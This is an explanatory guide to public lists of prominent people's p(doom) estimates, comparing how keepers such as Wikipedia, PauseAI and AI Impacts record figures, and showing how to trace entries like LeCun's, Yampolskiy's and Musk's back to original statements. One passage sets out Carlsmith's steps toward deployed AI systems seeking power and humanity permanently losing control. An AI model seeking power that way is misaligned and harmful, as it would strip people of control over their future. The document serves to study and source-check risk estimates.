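# Public lists of prominent people's p(doom) figures: how to trace, check, date and use them

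## The lists, who keeps them and what each records

P(doom), short for "probability of doom", is the probability that a person gives to AI causing a catastrophe, such as human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. People usually state it as a percentage. The notation comes from probability theory, where P(A) is the probability of an event A. "Doom" has no agreed definition, so one person's 20% may be the chance that everyone is dead by 2100, while another's is the chance that the future goes badly in some looser sense, at no particular date.

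Many of these figures began as answers on podcasts, posts on social media or remarks to reporters. Since 2020, various people and organisations have gathered them on public pages. The two best known are a table in Wikipedia's article on p(doom) and the *List of p(doom) values* kept by PauseAI, a group campaigning to halt development of the most powerful AI. Journalists, campaigners and researchers quote these lists, often without having seen the original statement, meaning the person's words and the question they were answering. Each entry gives a name, a figure and, depending on the list, a date, a note or a link to a source. Because the keepers of the lists record very different details, the lists vary in how much a reader can learn about the original statement from an entry.

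### Origin of the term

The earliest known use of "p(doom)" is in a comment that the programmer Tim Tyler posted on 25 May 2009 on LessWrong, the main forum of the rationalist community (a loose movement of people who try to reason in explicit probabilities, many of them worried about AI). Tyler, a sceptic, asked why p(doom) had been "so consistently overestimated". One of his guesses was attention-seeking, and he noted that people paid attention when the astronomer Martin Rees mentioned a probability of 0.5 in his book *Our Final Century*. Rees's figure was the chance that present civilisation would last to the end of the century, whatever the threat. Tyler's comment doesn't mention AI and uses the term for doom in general, a meaning that later narrowed to doom from AI.

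For a long time, Wikipedia gave a different origin for the term. The August 2025 version of its article "P(doom)" said the term originated as "an inside joke among AI researchers". That wording may come from a July 2023 ABC News headline, cited in the article, which said p(doom) started as "a dark in-joke". Tyler had complained about Wikipedia's wording on the article's talk page seven months earlier, in January 2025. By March 2026, the article instead described the term as a shorthand among rationalists and AI researchers. The December 2026 version also names Tyler, but adds "presumably". That caution seems right, since an old comment on one forum can't rule out an older one elsewhere.

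A correction from the person best placed to make it took at least seven months to reach the text. This is a small matter, but the same volunteers maintain the table of figures further down the page.

### From a spreadsheet to the front page

The first list covered disasters of every kind, with AI as one cause among several. Michael Aird's *Database of existential risk estimates* (2020) announced a spreadsheet, built for the research group Convergence Analysis, of every numerical estimate he could find of human extinction or similarly extreme outcomes. Aird thought people were relying on too few numbers. He guessed that most of his readers had seen only one set of estimates, from an informal survey of specialists in 2008 (it had 13 participants, according to a later paper). He expected the figures in the philosopher Toby Ord's then-new book, *The Precipice*, to play the same role for another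 dozen years. When only a few estimates circulate, people anchor on them and then treat each other's agreement as confirmation. Aird hoped that more estimates would pull in different directions and partly cancel out.

He also put a blank copy of the spreadsheet at the top of the post so that readers could write down their own figures before looking at anyone else's. Hardly anyone has copied this. The closest equivalent is an app for thinking through how probable various outcomes are, which appeared at the end of an early, undated version of PauseAI's list.

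Aird called the database a "living document", took corrections as comments on the spreadsheet, and last updated it on 1 May 2023. The only list based directly on it is AI Impacts' *Quantitative Estimates of AI Risk*, a wiki page that draws heavily on the database but covers only AI. AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, still labels the page an early draft and last changed it on 1 December 2023.

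By then the press had started using the term. OpenAI had released its model GPT-4 in March 2023, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists behind modern neural networks, had begun to warn the public about where the technology might lead. On 6 December the New York Times ran an article by Kevin Roose on p(doom) as a grim new metric in Silicon Valley. The next day, Fast Company published *P(doom) is AI's latest apocalypse metric. Here's how to calculate your score* (2023), which collected the scores of several people in the industry. Business Insider published *What's your (p)doom?* (2023) the same day. It introduced p(doom) as a score out of 100, but then gave its writer's own p(doom) as "maybe 0.05", which could mean either 5% or 0.05%.

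In the March 2026 version of Wikipedia's list, five of the 31 entries rely on the Fast Company article and two on the Times article.

PauseAI's list dates from about the same time. It was online by 12 March 2024, when Roman Yampolskiy, the computer scientist who now has its top entry, linked to it in a post giving his own figure. Wikipedia's table probably followed in June 2024, because many of its references have access dates of 17 to 19 June.

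For two years after that, the lists had a fairly small readership. Then, in September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned as a researcher at the AI company Anthropic and accused the leading laboratories of gambling with people's lives, in a post that drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, backed him with a figure of his own, and many people learned for the first time that AI researchers calculate such figures. Explanations and new lists soon followed. Axios published *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) on 9 September, and a day later Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) gathered warnings from nine experts. Within the same week, Shendruk (2026) objected in *Stop trusting the extinction math* that p(doom) sounds scientific but has no data behind it.

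Wikipedia's table grew from 31 entries in March 2026 to 39 on 5 December, and four of the 39 are dated September or October.

### The lists side by side

Two pages of quotations and two charts also belong in the comparison. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* is a page of quotations on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue against building superhuman AI. ControlAI, which campaigns for limits on such systems, keeps a much longer one. Globaia's *How It Could Go* is a set of interactive charts for general readers, one of which plots p(doom) figures. Simon Fraser University's chart, *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position*, accompanies William Leiss and Richard Smith's book *Artificial Intelligence and Human Extinction Risk*.

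| List and keeper | Purpose | Who gets in | Fields | Source rule | Last known update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database of Michael Aird | Give people more estimates to weigh | Any person or group with a numerical estimate of existential risk | Estimator, date, event, estimate, source, whether Aird had read the source, notes | A source for each estimate; informal ones count | 1 May 2023 |
| Wiki page of AI Impacts | Research reference | People working in AI safety (15 people, 25 estimates) | Estimator, year, event, probability, source, "Most Recent?" | A source for each estimate; private conversations count | 1 December 2023 |
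| List of PauseAI | Campaign for a pause | No stated rule (22 people, 4 groups, 5 comparison risks) | Name, role, figure, sometimes a note | Each figure links to its source | Copy of May 2026 |
| Wikipedia table, volunteer editors | Encyclopaedia article | No rule in the article (39 people) | Name, picture, figure, date, notes, reference | References to press articles, videos and posts | 5 December 2026 |
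| Quotation page of If Anyone Builds It | Support for the book's argument | Prominent AI scientists and engineers (11, all signatories of a 2023 statement on extinction risk) | Quotation, year, sometimes the interviewer's question | The person's own words | Latest quotation from 2025 |
| Quotation page of ControlAI | Campaign for limits on AI | Figures from industry, science, public life and policy | Quotation, month and year, source link | The person's own words, with a link | Copy of June 2026 |
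| Chart of Globaia | Explanation for general readers | Surveys, people with a figure, people on record without one | Figure, kind of question, wording, date, citation | Only figures that Globaia could trace to the person's own words | September 2026 or later |
| Leiss and Smith's chart at Simon Fraser University | Companion to a book | Researchers, industry leaders, public intellectuals | Figure or range, group by outlook, mark for people who build or fund AI | One general line for the whole chart | Undated |

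### The event behind the figure

AI Impacts' table is the one to read first when comparing two people's figures, because it has a column for what each person was estimating. Adam Gleave, an AI safety researcher, has three rows, all from one conversation in 2019, whereas a list with one row per person would include only one of his estimates. He gave a 60–70% chance that AI causes a significant risk of harm if the field of AI safety does nothing, 30–40% if it makes a middling effort, and 10–20% if it makes its best effort.

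The last column, "Most Recent?", is easy to misread because it covers more than recency. A "Yes" means that AI Impacts knew of no later public estimate and that the figure was the person's best guess overall. A "No" can therefore mark a figure that the person has dropped, or one that they still hold under some condition, like Gleave's first and third. Each of the 15 people has exactly one "Yes". This information is as of December 2023.

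The page also has the working behind two of the estimates. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith multiplied six probabilities, each of them conditional on the earlier steps:

- 65% that advanced, planning, strategically aware AI systems become possible and affordable to build by 2070;
- 80% that there are strong incentives to build them;
- 40% that safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to deploy;
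- 65% that some of the deployed systems then seek power in highly damaging ways;
- 40% that this grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power;
- 95% that such an outcome counts as an existential catastrophe.

The product of Carlsmith's probabilities is 0.051, which appears as 5% in his row for 2021. By 2022 his estimate was above 10%. Peter Wildeford, a forecaster, divided the century into thirteen scenarios and gave each a probability. The five in which AI causes the disaster add up to 25.2%, but his row in the table has 22% because he had since changed his estimate. The source for the new figure is a Slack channel and a private conversation, so readers have to take it on trust, whereas they can redo Carlsmith's arithmetic themselves.

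The AI Impacts list descends from Aird's spreadsheet but omits some of what Aird recorded. Aird had a column for notes and another headed "Have I properly read the source myself?". In a copy from May 2020, the answer is "Yes" for eight of the nine AI estimates. No later list records this. Aird's note beside Paul Christiano's 10% says that Christiano had made the number up and would give different ones if asked again. AI Impacts kept the 10% and dropped the note, although a paragraph above its table names Christiano among several people whose estimates are only glimpses of their thinking.

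The figures listed for Christiano, who helped invent the standard method for training chatbots on human feedback, measure different things. AI Impacts' table lists 10%, from 2019, as the amount by which failing to align AI makes the future worse in expectation. Business Insider had him at 10–20% for AI taking over and killing most humans. *If Anyone Builds It* quotes him from 2023 as giving 20% that most humans die within ten years of building powerful AI, and 46% that humanity has irreversibly messed up its future by then. Wikipedia's table has 50%. He may have changed his mind a little, but what the figures measure differs too much to tell from the numbers alone.

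Wikipedia's entry for Christiano has a footnote with most of this information. The editors put such details in footnotes because the "Notes" column holds a description of the person ("American technology journalist", for example). Thirteen of the 39 entries have a footnote. For the other 26, readers have to open the reference to find out what event the figure is about.

PauseAI warns at the top of its list that people define p(doom) differently and often leave out the time horizon. Its own broad definition includes an AI takeover, a biological weapon that AI creates, social collapse after a cyberattack, and a nuclear war that AI causes. The early version of the list had short notes on some figures. According to these notes, the figure from Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, was specifically about AI takeover, and Hinton's was the chance of extinction in the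 next 30 years without regulation. The version from about November 2024 has no note for Buterin, and its note for Hinton instead covers which of his remarks is more recent.

Globaia judged that the people on its chart were answering at least four different questions: whether AI will kill everyone, whether it will end or permanently subjugate humanity, whether humans will lose control of it, and whether things will simply go very badly. Each question has its own marker shape, so readers can quickly see which figures to compare. Globaia has to decide which question a vague speaker had in mind, but readers can hover over the row to see the wording and contest the decision.

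Even the marker shapes don't show whether a person thinks the world cannot prevent a catastrophe or thinks it can but won't. In a long note on their quotation page, Yudkowsky and Soares object to the whole practice of stating a single p(doom) because it merges these two groups. They worry that readers will mistake the second kind of pessimism for the first and give up. On PauseAI's list, for example, the entry for Joep Meindertsma, the group's founder, includes the remark that the remaining 60% consists largely of "we can pause", so his figure is partly a forecast of whether campaigns like his own succeed.

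### The person's own words

The two quotation pages have no column for the event, and often do not need one because they quote the sentence itself. Sometimes they also include the question, which can completely change what a figure means. If Anyone Builds It's page quotes Victoria Krakovna, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, as saying "like 20 percent or something". Her interviewer had asked for the probability of Krakovna herself dying from AI before 2100, but a table would list her answer as 20%, like any other p(doom). Wikipedia's table gives Jan Leike's p(doom) as 10–90%, but that range came from his interviewer, who said his own guess was between 10 and 90 per cent. Leike answered that he would probably give the same range.

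An accurate quotation can still mislead if it is cut short. If Anyone Builds It quotes Hinton as saying in 2024 that the existential threat is more than 50%. ControlAI includes the rest of the sentence, in which he adds, "I don't say that because there's other people think it's less". Hinton was distinguishing his own impression from the lower figure he gives after taking his colleagues' opinions into account. A reader who saw only the shorter quotation would get the more alarming half of his view. Wikipedia lists both figures, as 10–20% and above 50%.

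ControlAI's page is also the easiest place to follow how a person's statements change over time, because it has several dated quotations for most of the prominent names. Sam Altman of OpenAI has eight, from February 2015 to October 2025. Elon Musk spoke of "only 20% chance of annihilation" in February 2025, without giving a timeframe. A month later he told Senator Ted Cruz "20% likely, maybe 10%", and when Cruz asked about the timeframe, he said five to ten years. Only a few of the quotations contain a number, so the page is of little use for comparing figures and is better for checking a figure found elsewhere.

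Globaia tries to have both the chart and the words. Every value on its chart, according to the text beside it, is one that the person stated, and where the designers could not trace a figure to the person's own words they removed it. People who have spoken about the risk without giving a number go into a separate band, with what they said. Nobody's strong language becomes a percentage. (Aird had done much the same in one instance in 2020: a reader sent him a prediction of doom by the physicist Frank Tipler, and Aird added the quotation but left the estimate column empty.)

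This is the strictest rule any of the keepers has adopted, and it leaves several prominent people without a dot. A reader who remembers a figure for one of them from another list can tell that Globaia failed to find the original, but not whether the figure is wrong or just hard to trace. The rule ensures only that a person said a number. The reader still has to judge from the wording whether they meant it seriously or, like Leike, were agreeing with somebody else's.

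Leiss and Smith's chart is the hardest of the lists to check. Its one source line gives only general categories: interviews, surveys, social media posts and public statements. A reader who doubts a figure has to search the web for its source.

The lists also differ in how they record dates. Wikipedia's editors added a date column after March 2026, and 30 of the 39 entries now have something in it, though not always the day the person spoke. PauseAI's list gives dates only in a few notes. Globaia marks a revised estimate with a dashed arrow, so the old figure stays visible beside the new one. When a Wikipedia editor changes a figure, the old one remains only in earlier versions of the article.

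### Who gets in, and in what company

Three of the keepers promote a cause. PauseAI ends its list with an invitation to join, ControlAI campaigns for limits on AI, and If Anyone Builds It exists to support a book whose title is a warning. These purposes affect which people the keepers choose and the setting in which the figures appear, but don't by themselves show that the figures are wrong. Where a figure links to a podcast, readers can listen and check it themselves.

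All eleven people on If Anyone Builds It's page signed the 2023 statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The page is open about this criterion, which excludes people like Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and thinks AI is less likely than an asteroid to wipe out humanity. PauseAI includes LeCun and a group of professional forecasters whose estimate is very low, but it leaves out the investor Marc Andreessen and the software engineer Grady Booch, who are at or near 0% in Wikipedia's table. ControlAI is a campaign, but its selection is broad enough to include Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, who says that people should prepare for succession by AI and not fear it.

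Lists kept by neutral parties also have a selection problem. As Aird noted in 2020, people who publish estimates of existential risk are mostly those already worried about it. People who think the idea is silly rarely produce a number. AI Impacts builds this bias into its table by covering people who work in AI safety. Wikipedia's table also includes journalists, a live streamer and the founder of a voice-generation website, but the article has no stated rule for who qualifies. Between August 2025 and March 2026, editors removed four people (Sutton, the academic David Duvenaud, the forecaster Eli Lifland and Paul Crowley of Anthropic) and added two. By December they had removed Roko Mijic, whose entry listed a negative probability, and added nine people, including Duvenaud, who returned to the list. Differences between statistics computed from the table at different times therefore partly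 reflect who was added or removed.

PauseAI has a comparable process in principle. Its website is kept in an open repository, where outsiders can propose changes for the group to accept or refuse. Copies of the list can change independently of the original. The French sister group, Pause IA, translated it as *Classement p(doom) des scientifiques*, a ranking of "scientists" that includes Elon Musk and Lina Khan, a lawyer who was then head of the US competition regulator. The French version also mistranslates Meindertsma's remark, so that the remaining 60% are apparently people who consider that "we can pause".

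Leiss and Smith's chart groups people by whether they think outside control of AI is sufficient, solvable with effort, inadequate or hopeless. It also marks those who build or fund the systems in question, which Leiss and Smith describe as an observation about professional constraints, not an accusation. The mark is useful, and none of the other lists has one. But sorting people by their reasoning requires interpretation, and the chart does not give a source for each entry, so readers cannot check the interpretation.

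In the version from about November 2024, PauseAI's list ran from the lowest figure to the highest, starting with LeCun's. By May 2026, PauseAI had reversed the order, putting Yampolskiy at the top, and had added five familiar dangers among the people: ten trigger pulls of Russian roulette, a gunshot wound to the chest, one trigger pull of Russian roulette, BASE jumping every week for a year, and the yearly risk of a shark attack.

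The positions of the roulette entries are easy to verify. With one bullet in six chambers, the chance of dying from a single pull is 1/6, or about 17%, and that entry sits between Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Khan. With a fresh spin before each pull, the chance of dying within ten pulls is 1 − (5/6)^10, or about 84%. PauseAI correctly places that entry between Yudkowsky and Dan Hendrycks, who are above 95% and above 80% in Wikipedia's table.

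Comparing the figures with familiar dangers helps readers feel what the percentages mean. Ten or fifteen per cent can sound small in a discussion of technology, but not in Russian roulette. The comparisons also make the figures seem more solid than they are. The odds in Russian roulette come from counting chambers, while the p(doom) figure listed next to them may be an offhand answer to a podcast host. The time periods differ too. The shark risk is for one year, the BASE jumping risk is for a year of weekly jumps, and many of the p(doom) figures have no end date. The shark comparison is also too mild in one respect, because an attack happens to one swimmer, while p(doom) concerns a catastrophe for humanity.

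Globaia also compares p(doom) with ordinary risks, using the safety limits that regulators set for things like dams, and it handles time more carefully by converting p(doom) figures to annual risks. If P is the chance of disaster by 2100 and p is the chance in any one year, then surviving to 2100 means surviving about 75 years in a row, so 1 − P = (1 − p)^75. A 3% chance by 2100 is roughly 1 in 2,500 a year, four times the 1 in 10,000 that Globaia gives as the tolerated risk for an existing dam. The formula assumes the same risk every year, which few people who worry about AI believe, but it puts both sides of the comparison in the same units. Globaia doesn't convert figures that have no end date, and PauseAI says the figures on its own list often lack one.

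## Tracing an entry back to the original statement

Converting a p(doom) figure to an annual risk, or comparing it with Russian roulette, makes sense only if the person really gave that figure. Readers can check this by following the source chain, meaning the steps from an entry through its cited source back to the original statement. Some chains have a single step. For example, Wikipedia's entry for Emad Mostaque, the founder of Stability AI, cites a post in which he wrote "My P(doom) is 50%", so a reader only needs to open that post. Other chains pass through a news article and lead to another list, or to a recording in which somebody else says the number.

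### The steps, and when to stop

1. Open the source that the entry cites. Wikipedia's references are at the foot of the article. On PauseAI's list the link is behind the percentage, which was easy to miss until PauseAI added an instruction to press it, some time before the end of 2024. The title of a reference isn't enough. Wikipedia's reference for Elon Musk has "20%" in its headline, but he said "10% or 20%".
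2. Check whether the source quotes the person or only reports a figure. Words in quotation marks are a claim about what someone said, which a reader can test. A sentence like "she puts the risk at 10%" may paraphrase an interview, but it may also be a journalist's conversion of a vaguer remark, or a copy from a list.
3. Follow the source's own links, including any at the very end. If it has none, search for the person's name together with the figure and look for the earliest page that has both. Odd phrases are often more useful than the figure in such a search, because writers tend to copy them along with it.
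4. Find the recording, transcript or post. Note the time in a recording, so that the next person doesn't have to listen to two hours of it, and check an automatic transcript against the sound.
5. Copy the question and the answer, word for word. The event and the deadline are often only in the question, as with Krakovna's 20%, which was the chance of her own death.
6. Write down who first uttered the number. It may have been the person in the entry, but it may also have been the interviewer, or a third person talking about someone who wasn't there.

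Some chains don't lead to an original statement. If the last source neither quotes the person nor links to anything, or its link is dead and has no stored copy, the tracer searches the person's earlier posts and interviews. If that search also finds nothing, the tracer marks the entry "not traced" and records the last page reached and the date of the search.

The mark means only that the tracer did not find the words. If the person spoke about the risk without giving a number, the note should include what they said, since that is the best available evidence of their view.

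### LeCun and the asteroid

Wikipedia's table puts Yann LeCun's p(doom) at under 0.01%, with the footnote "Less likely than an asteroid wiping us out". It cites *Top AI researcher says AI will end humanity*, a TechRadar article by the freelance writer Wayne Williams, dated 7 April 2024. Williams writes that LeCun "places the chances at <0.01%" and adds the comparison with an asteroid. He presents neither as a quotation and doesn't mention an interview, a post or a date. His last line refers readers to "the list here" for other researchers' views.

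Williams doesn't name that list, but his wording leaves little doubt that he had read PauseAI's. In an older version of the list, PauseAI described LeCun as "one of three godfathers of AI, works at Meta" and added the note "less likely than an asteroid". Williams mentions the godfathers, Meta and the asteroid in one sentence. He also uses two of PauseAI's examples of doom, a biological weapon created by AI and a nuclear war caused by it.

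The best clue that Williams used PauseAI's list is the note on Geoffrey Hinton, which PauseAI has changed at least twice. An early version gave his estimate of the chance of extinction in the next 30 years without regulation. The older version that matches Williams's article has a note about AI wiping out humanity "in the next 20 years", and by about November 2024 the note was about a "Kinda 50-50" remark. Williams writes that Hinton sees a 10% chance that AI will "wipe us out in the next 20 years". One shared phrase could have come from a common source, such as an interview with LeCun, but so many matches in a short article, including one with a note that PauseAI later replaced, are hard to explain unless Williams had the list open. The remaining check is to open the link behind the word "here".

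Whatever the address turns out to be, the article is poor evidence for LeCun's figure because it doesn't quote him. The tracer has to go on to PauseAI's row for LeCun and follow the link behind the percentage to find a post or recording in which he gives a number, not another copy of the row. Pause IA's French list also has the asteroid comparison ("moins probable que la chute d'un astéroïde"), but only because it is a translation.

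LeCun has spoken about the risk many times, but his best-known remarks contain no percentage. In June 2023, Fortune reported that he considered the supposed threat to humanity "preposterously ridiculous". In 2024, the Wall Street Journal asked him whether AI would become clever enough to endanger people. He replied that this was "complete B.S.", as midian182 reported in *Meta's AI chief Yann LeCun calls AI apocalypse fears "complete B.S."* In September 2026, after he had left Meta and founded AMI Labs, Axios reported that he thought any guess was a wild one, but that doom was "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust".

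The nuclear comparison is a much weaker claim than the asteroid one. Most people think a nuclear holocaust is far more likely than an asteroid wiping out humanity, so someone could agree with LeCun's later remark and still have a p(doom) well above 0.01%. Someone who thinks every estimate is a wild guess may not have a figure at all.

In spring 2023 the writer Zvi Mowshowitz published a LessWrong post about an argument between LeCun and Eliezer Yudkowsky. In it he attributed to LeCun the view that AI poses "zero threat". Paul Christiano commented that the linked tweet "doesn't actually make this claim, or even imply it", and asked whether LeCun had publicly said so anywhere, or had even put the risk below 0.1%. Mowshowitz replied that he had seen LeCun express the view in several tweets over a period of months, but he edited the line. Wikipedia's table now gives a figure ten times lower than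 the 0.1% Christiano asked about.

Mowshowitz did have an argument, because LeCun had written that the worst that could happen was that people would fail to make such systems safe and then not deploy them. Taken literally, that leaves no room for a catastrophe. Christiano conceded that this suggested an unreasonably low estimate, but he distinguished "there is no threat" from "we will be able to see the threat and we will stop", and thought LeCun's position was closer to the second. This matters for a list because the second view is partly a prediction about how companies and governments will behave, so a person who holds it could raise their estimate a good deal after seeing a company carry on despite a visible threat.

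Another commenter in the thread had asked LeCun directly, and reported that he said his views were the same as those of Hinton and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. Wikipedia's table now lists two figures for Hinton, 10–20% and above 50%, and 5–50% for Aaronson. The comment is hearsay, and all three men may have changed their minds since, so it would be a mistake to assign Hinton's or Aaronson's figures to LeCun. The example does show that a number can poorly represent the views of someone who has mostly expressed them through comparisons.

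A search for LeCun's name and "asteroid" may also turn up a false match from the same argument, where he complained of "Scaremongering about an asteroid". He was accusing people who warn about AI and gave no estimate of any risk.

The 0.01% should therefore be marked "not traced", with the TechRadar article and PauseAI's row as the last pages reached. LeCun's opinion that the risk is very small is well documented. He may have given the number himself in a debate or a reply on social media, or somebody may have worked it out from the asteroid comparison.

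### Yampolskiy's nines

Wikipedia's p(doom) entry for Roman Yampolskiy cites his original statement directly. In a post on X on 12 March 2024, he wrote, "I am at 99.999999%", and linked to PauseAI's list.

Yampolskiy was writing in the first person about his own opinion, so his statement can count as the original source even though it links to the list. He seems to have used the list as a scale to place himself on. The early version of PauseAI's list has no row for him and a later one does, which is consistent with the group adding him after he spoke up.

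The post doesn't state a question, an event or a period, and the only hint at what "doom" means is on the linked page. A careful tracer would therefore copy PauseAI's definition as it stood that spring and keep it with the post. That definition is broad enough to cover disasters that many people would survive.

Press coverage immediately narrowed the meaning of the number. TechRadar gave it as the odds of AI "wiping out humanity", and a Windows Central headline gave it as the probability that AI "will end humanity". The post doesn't establish that Yampolskiy means this, though he may well mean it. Both articles drew on an earlier Business Insider report, in which Yampolskiy called Musk's estimate "a bit too conservative", and neither adds evidence that he gave the figure more than once.

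Yampolskiy's figure has also appeared with fewer nines. Altchek, in *Why this AI researcher thinks there's a 99.9% chance* (2024), reported that he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that his figure was 99.9% within the next hundred years. Liron Shapira's *Sitemap*, an index of the 2024 episodes of his podcast *Doom Debates*, lists a debate with Yampolskiy titled "50% vs. 99.999% P(Doom) from AI". Axios reported 99.99% in September 2026.

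These look like the same number with small differences in rounding. Subtracting each from 100% shows how far apart they are.

| Figure | Where it appears | Chance of escaping doom | Yampolskiy's own words? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | Altchek, on Fridman's podcast of June 2024 | 1 in 1,000 | Reported, not quoted |
| 99.99% | Axios, September 2026 | 1 in 10,000 | Reported, no source given |
| 99.999% | Episode title in the index of Shapira, 2024 | 1 in 100,000 | Title of the episode |
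| 99.999999% | Post on X, 12 March 2024 | 1 in 100 million | Yes |

The chance of escape differs by a factor of 100,000 between the first row and the last. Wikipedia's editors combine the two figures into one entry, "99.9%–99.999999%", which a reader could easily mistake for a range that Yampolskiy gave. The higher figure comes from a post with no time limit, and the lower one comes from a conversation about the next hundred years.

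The 99.9% also needs to be checked against the conversation itself, because Altchek's article gives the number only in reported speech. Fridman may have proposed it, or Yampolskiy may have said something longer that Altchek shortened. The conversation lasted more than two hours, so a searchable transcript saves a lot of time. Altchek does include the reasoning, that humanity's survival depends on writing extremely complex software with no bugs for a hundred years. That argument can make a person nearly certain, but it doesn't lead to a specific figure such as 99.9%.

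### Leike and the interviewer's range

Jan Leike's entry of 10–90% comes from an interview he gave while leading alignment work at OpenAI. Wikipedia cites the Fast Company article for it, but the original is an episode of the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers advice non-profit. 80,000 Hours published a full transcript, so readers can check the figure without relying on press coverage.

The transcript matters because two compilations disagree about who gave the range of 10% to 90%. *If Anyone Builds It* prints an exchange in which the interviewer gives the range and Leike only agrees with it. *Sources for "You have no idea how terrified AI scientists actually are"*, the online reference list for a video, attributes the words "it's more than 10% less than 90%" to Leike and links to the recording at 1 hour, 16 minutes and 1 second.

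The version on If Anyone Builds It is better evidence than the document for the video because it includes both speakers and the sentence that connects them. The document for the video has only a fragment, which can obscure who is speaking. The most useful detail in either is the timestamp, because a minute of listening to the recording is enough to establish who said the words.

If the interviewer did speak first, the tracer should attribute the range to him and the agreement to Leike. Leike adopted the range in public, so the entry isn't wrong, but it is weaker evidence than a figure he came up with alone. He said "probably", and he might also have agreed if the interviewer had suggested 5 to 50 per cent.

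### Musk's own figure and the one from a podcast

Musk's 10–20% began in a similar way. At the Abundance Summit in March 2024 he said that there was some chance of AI ending humanity, and went on, "I probably agree with Geoff Hinton that it's about 10% or 20%". TechRadar quotes the whole remark. The article that is no use for LeCun is therefore decent evidence for Musk, and a tracer has to judge a source separately for each person in it. (Even here, the article has a trace of copying. Williams puts the summit "earlier this month", but his article came out in April. He seems to have kept the phrase from a report written in March.)

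When Musk gave a figure of 10–20%, he attributed it to Hinton. Hinton has explained that his estimate already takes his colleagues' opinions into account. If a table lists both men at 10–20%, the two entries are therefore not independent judgements.

Musk's estimates have stayed in roughly the same range since. In Riyadh in October 2024, he gave a 10% to 20% chance that AI "goes bad", according to Fortune (2024). His two statements from early 2025 in ControlAI's *AI Industry Leaders* are also in that range. PolitiQuote, an index of public figures' statements with automatic transcripts, has a clip in which he says the future is "80%, maybe 90% likely to be awesome" and mentions a 10% chance of something like *Terminator*.

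Retellings tend to keep only the top of a range. Musk told Senator Ted Cruz "20% likely, maybe 10%" on Cruz's podcast. When Cruz brought up the interview on the television programme *The View* in September 2026, Creepy Catalog's *Ted Cruz Went on 'The View'* reported in its headline that Musk had told him AI has a 20% chance of killing everyone, leaving out the "maybe 10%". Axios was more careful the same month and wrote that Musk had put the risk "as high as 20%". A recording of the original conversation exists, so there is no reason to cite a retelling for what Musk said.

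A different figure for Musk, 20–30%, is much less reliably sourced. The video's source document has a section headed with his name and the year 2023, which contains the sentence "His probability of an existential catastrophe is around 20-30%." The word "His" indicates that someone else was talking about Musk, and whoever compiled the document put the statement under Musk's name instead of the speaker's. Elsewhere, the same document correctly lists a remark by the computer scientist Stuart Russell about Hinton's expectations under Russell's name, so this was probably a mistake rather than the compiler's usual practice.

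The entry cites a post on X as its route to a podcast by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology. The long number in the address of an X post encodes when it was posted. Here, that is 3 November 2023, the same date as the institute's episode *Dan Hendrycks on Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023). The first chapter of the episode covers Musk's new AI company, xAI, and lasts 2 minutes and 41 seconds.

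The speaker was therefore very probably Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, although it could have been the host. According to TIME, Hendrycks advised xAI on safety, so he may have heard the figure from Musk in person. But readers can't check a private conversation, and we don't know what event Musk had in mind. Once somebody has listened to the opening chapter and confirmed that the voice is Hendrycks's, the entry should give the figure as his report of Musk's view.

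Some list keepers treated the 20–30% figure as Musk's own. The source document also reproduces a list by a group called Secure Future AI, which has "Elon Musk: 20-30%" and doesn't attribute the figure to anyone else. PauseAI may once have done the same. The early version of its list, which runs from low to high, placed Musk just after Yoshua Bengio, whose figure is 20%. The version that Williams apparently used placed Musk before Dario Amodei, who is at 10–25%. A change from 20–30% to 10–20% would explain the move, and by then Musk had given the lower figure himself. If that is what happened, PauseAI rightly replaced a report of what Musk said with his own statement.

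Wikipedia's table listed Musk at 10–20%, then at "c. 10–30%" in at least one version from between June 2025 and March 2026, and at "c. 10–20%" again in December 2026. All three versions cite the same Business Insider article about the Abundance Summit, so the editors must have changed the figure without changing the source. They may have merged Musk's own range with the second-hand 20–30%, which would give 10–30%, but no reference in the entry confirms this. A reader who opened the article would have noticed the problem, because the top figure in Musk's remark is 20%.

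Hinton once made the same kind of second-hand attribution when he said in a video that Yudkowsky was "99.999" per cent confident that AI will end in disaster. This time the other side corrected it, in a note on If Anyone Builds It, the website for Yudkowsky's book. The note says that this is not his view, and that five nines would be "an insane degree of confidence". Wikipedia lists his figure as above 95%. A figure of 95% leaves a 1 in 20 chance of avoiding doom, compared with 1 in 100,000 at 99.999%.

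Hinton is one of the most respected people in the field and has no obvious motive to misrepresent Yudkowsky, but Yudkowsky's side has denied the 99.999% figure that Hinton attributed to him. Even an eminent speaker's report is therefore no substitute for the person's own statement. Anyone who finds 99.999% attached to Yudkowsky's name should reject it and doesn't need to search for the original.

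### Circular sourcing

Sourcing is circular when a list cites a source that took the figure from that list or another one. The citation looks like outside confirmation but only leads back to a list. Circularity is proven only when it is visible on the source's page, for example if the source names the list or reproduces its rows. Shared wording, shared mistakes and the order of publication can suggest circularity, sometimes very strongly, but they don't prove it.

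The video's source document reproduces Secure Future AI's list, names the group and links to its page. Musk's second-hand figure of 20–30% therefore appears in the document twice, once from the podcast and once from the list, and a reader could conclude that two sources agree. Secure Future AI probably got the range from the podcast as well, since no other origin for it is known. This last step is a guess, but if it is right, both entries come from a single sentence by someone other than Musk.

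The citation chain for LeCun's figure is the most important suspected case because it involves the two best-known lists. Wikipedia cites TechRadar, and matching phrases make it very likely that TechRadar's writer, Williams, took the figure from PauseAI. Opening the link at the end of his article would show which list he recommended, but only he could confirm that he took this number from it.

There is much less reason to suspect that Wikipedia's short-lived 10–30% for Musk is circular. An editor may have copied the 30 from a list, misread something, or combined two sources and cited only one. Yampolskiy's and Leike's entries are not circular. Yampolskiy's post links to a list but states his own view, and Leike's range comes from a recorded conversation, whichever of the two men said it first.

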